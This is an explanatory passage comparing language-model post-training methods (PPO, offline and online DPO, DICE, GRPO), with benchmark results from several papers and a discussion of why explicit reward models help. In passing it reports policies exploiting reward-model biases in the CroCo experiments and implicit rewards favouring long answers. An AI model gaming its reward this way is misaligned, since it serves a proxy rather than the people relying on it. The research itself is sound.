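With the larger reward model and unlabeled prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46 to 62 percent. But mixing more math and coding prompts into the general set didn't improve the overall average.

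PPO training also took much longer, at about three days plus 10 hours for the reward model, compared with 9 hours for DPO. Generating new answers took up more than 95 percent of PPO's training time.

### Fresh answers without a value network

Besides using a value network, PPO differs from ordinary DPO in that it trains on newly generated answers, gets their scores from a separate source, can use unlabeled prompts and uses more compute. Several methods have only some of these features.

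| Method | New answers from the policy | Source of scores | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | None | Labels collected in advance | No |
| Iterated DPO with the implicit reward | Every round | The DPO model itself | No |
| Iterated or online DPO | Every round or every step | Explicit reward model or checking program | No |
| GRPO | Every step | Explicit reward model or checking program | No |
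| PPO | Every step | Explicit reward model or checking program | Yes |

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of fresh answers by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and changing only how often the model that wrote the answers received the policy's latest weights. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers. In every version, a checking program scored the mathematics answers and an explicit reward model scored the answers to general instructions.

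On Math500, a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 47.4 percent to 53.7 with offline DPO and to between 57 and 59 with every version that used fresher answers. Updating the answer-generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 27.3 percent to 53.2 with offline DPO and 83.1 with online DPO. GRPO was about level with online DPO in mathematics and reached 75.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Training on fresh answers can therefore outperform offline DPO by a large margin without a value network.

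Online training doesn't always improve on offline DPO. In the multilingual experiments in *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved the model's score by about 0.6, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting point. *CroCo* attributes the online result to the policy learning to exploit biases in the reward model. Developers still test which method works for individual models, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes trials of offline, online and combined DPO.

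### Labeling new pairs with the implicit reward

Iterated DPO can also work without an explicit reward model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu et al., 2024) introduced DICE, a method in which a DPO-trained model writes 16 answers to each prompt and uses its own implicit reward to pick the best and worst for the next round of training. About half of the training data still comes from the original human or AI labels, to limit the damage from errors in the implicit reward.

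Ranking by the raw implicit reward strongly favored long answers. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each character, sized so that the chosen and rejected answers have about the same average length. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with only new pairs, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.9 percent with the penalty and 13.3 percent without it, compared with 12.7 percent for the starting model.

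After two rounds of the full DICE method, Zephyr reached 20.7 percent, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18.2 to 27.6 percent. Two more rounds of training on the old pairs brought the Llama model to at most 22.5 percent and made Zephyr worse than before. DICE stopped improving the models after three rounds.

Chen and colleagues also compared the implicit reward's labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of the model's own answers. The two agreed 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 percent for an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences. This conflicts with Lin and colleagues' experiments, in which iterated DPO worked better with an explicit reward model. The results may differ because Lin and colleagues tuned both kinds of reward separately, while Chen and colleagues trained theirs with a software package's recommended settings.

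### Why would a reward model help if it adds no information?

Online DPO usually trains an explicit reward model on the same preference pairs as ordinary DPO, then uses it to label new answers. Learning from a fixed reward model adds no information about people's preferences, as Huang and colleagues pointed out about value networks, so it isn't obvious why the new labels should help.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 2025 paper, proves that DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward model produce the same policy under three conditions: the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios, training finds the best fit, and the policy can represent the resulting optimum. Both methods then fit the same labels with the same set of functions, so the best reward model is the DPO policy's own implicit reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. A policy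 is always the optimum for its own implicit reward, so reinforcement learning returns the DPO policy. This holds even if the preference pairs cover few of the possible answers.

The results were different in real training. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both approaches. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and an explicit reward model picked the best and worst. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human ones.

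| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass over the original pairs brought the smaller model only to 52.2 percent, so extra training steps don't explain the whole gap. A value network doesn't explain it either, because the training didn't use one.

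The paper considers five other explanations. It rejects the idea that fresh answers add information about preferences, for the reason above. A difference in how the methods hold the policy to the reference model can't fully explain the gap, because both used the same loss. Online training also doesn't seem to win by making the optimization easier with redundant data. When the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts, the win rates rose by only about half a point. To test whether explicit reward models benefit more from varied data, they trained on a narrower set of summaries from a single model. Online DPO still raised the DPO model's win rate from 56.8 to 65.2 percent.

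The experiments don't rule out the fifth explanation, that explicit reward models generalize better. The appendix acknowledges this, although the main text lists that explanation among those ruled out. Explicit reward models fitted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards did and were better at picking the best of up to 25 summaries. According to the appendix, however, this leaves the cause of the better fit unexplained.

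The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can learn a simple rule for judging. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal under such rules, while DPO has to search a much larger set of policies with the same data.

If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the researchers limited summaries to two words, which makes writing easier. Online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. In another, the true reward measured overlap with a hidden human summary, so an accurate judge would have to know that summary. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

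Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. There are far fewer two-word summaries than longer ones, so the original pairs may already cover most of the good ones. In the overlap test, the reward model had no access to the hidden summary, and its labels may have been poor. Razin and colleagues' test with Hamiltonian cycles also counts against a general rule, because the implicit reward classified routes almost perfectly even though its policy couldn't generate a valid one.

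### PPO against online methods

To find out what the value network itself contributes, we can compare PPO with an online method that lacks one. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports such a comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% |
| Iterated DPO | 48.8% |
| PPO | 52.5% |
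| GRPO | 56.3% |

GRPO also beat PPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring 28.4 percent to PPO's 26.9 percent. PPO beat iterated DPO, but most of its lead came from one benchmark, and the two were level on olympiad problems. The iterated DPO runs also used different software. The VC-PPO results suggest that a better-trained value network might have put PPO ahead of GRPO.

Other recent results don't show a clear lead for PPO either. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a modified form of iterated DPO averaged 47.8 percent on mathematics. Simple-RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model, averaged 45.7 percent.

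Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared algorithms using the same model family, data source and software. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0 percent on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the five methods tested were within 0.54 points of each other. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm mattered mostly for producing answers in the required format. The rankings also changed with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, scored more than 10 points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but 2 points above it at 7 billion. Li's main comparison doesn't include PPO, and its online runs stop at 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the changes in ranking are a reason not to assume that PPO's lead over DPO at one size will hold at another.

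### The length of the answers

The studies that favored PPO used short answers, while reasoning models can write more than 20,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens for dialogue and 1,024 for programming, and Ivison and colleagues capped them at 1,024. The summaries in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* had at most 53 tokens.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* predicts that online training will have a larger advantage on tasks that require longer planning. Even if that is right, the advantage would come from the reward model and the restricted search, and it could appear in online DPO or GRPO as much as in PPO. It could be attributed to the value network only if PPO's lead over those methods also grew with answer length.

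Ivison and colleagues' PPO recipe beat DPO at an answer length of 1,024 tokens, but it could easily fail at 10,000. They copied their value network from the reward model and set λ to 0.95, and the same two choices later made PPO collapse in long reasoning.
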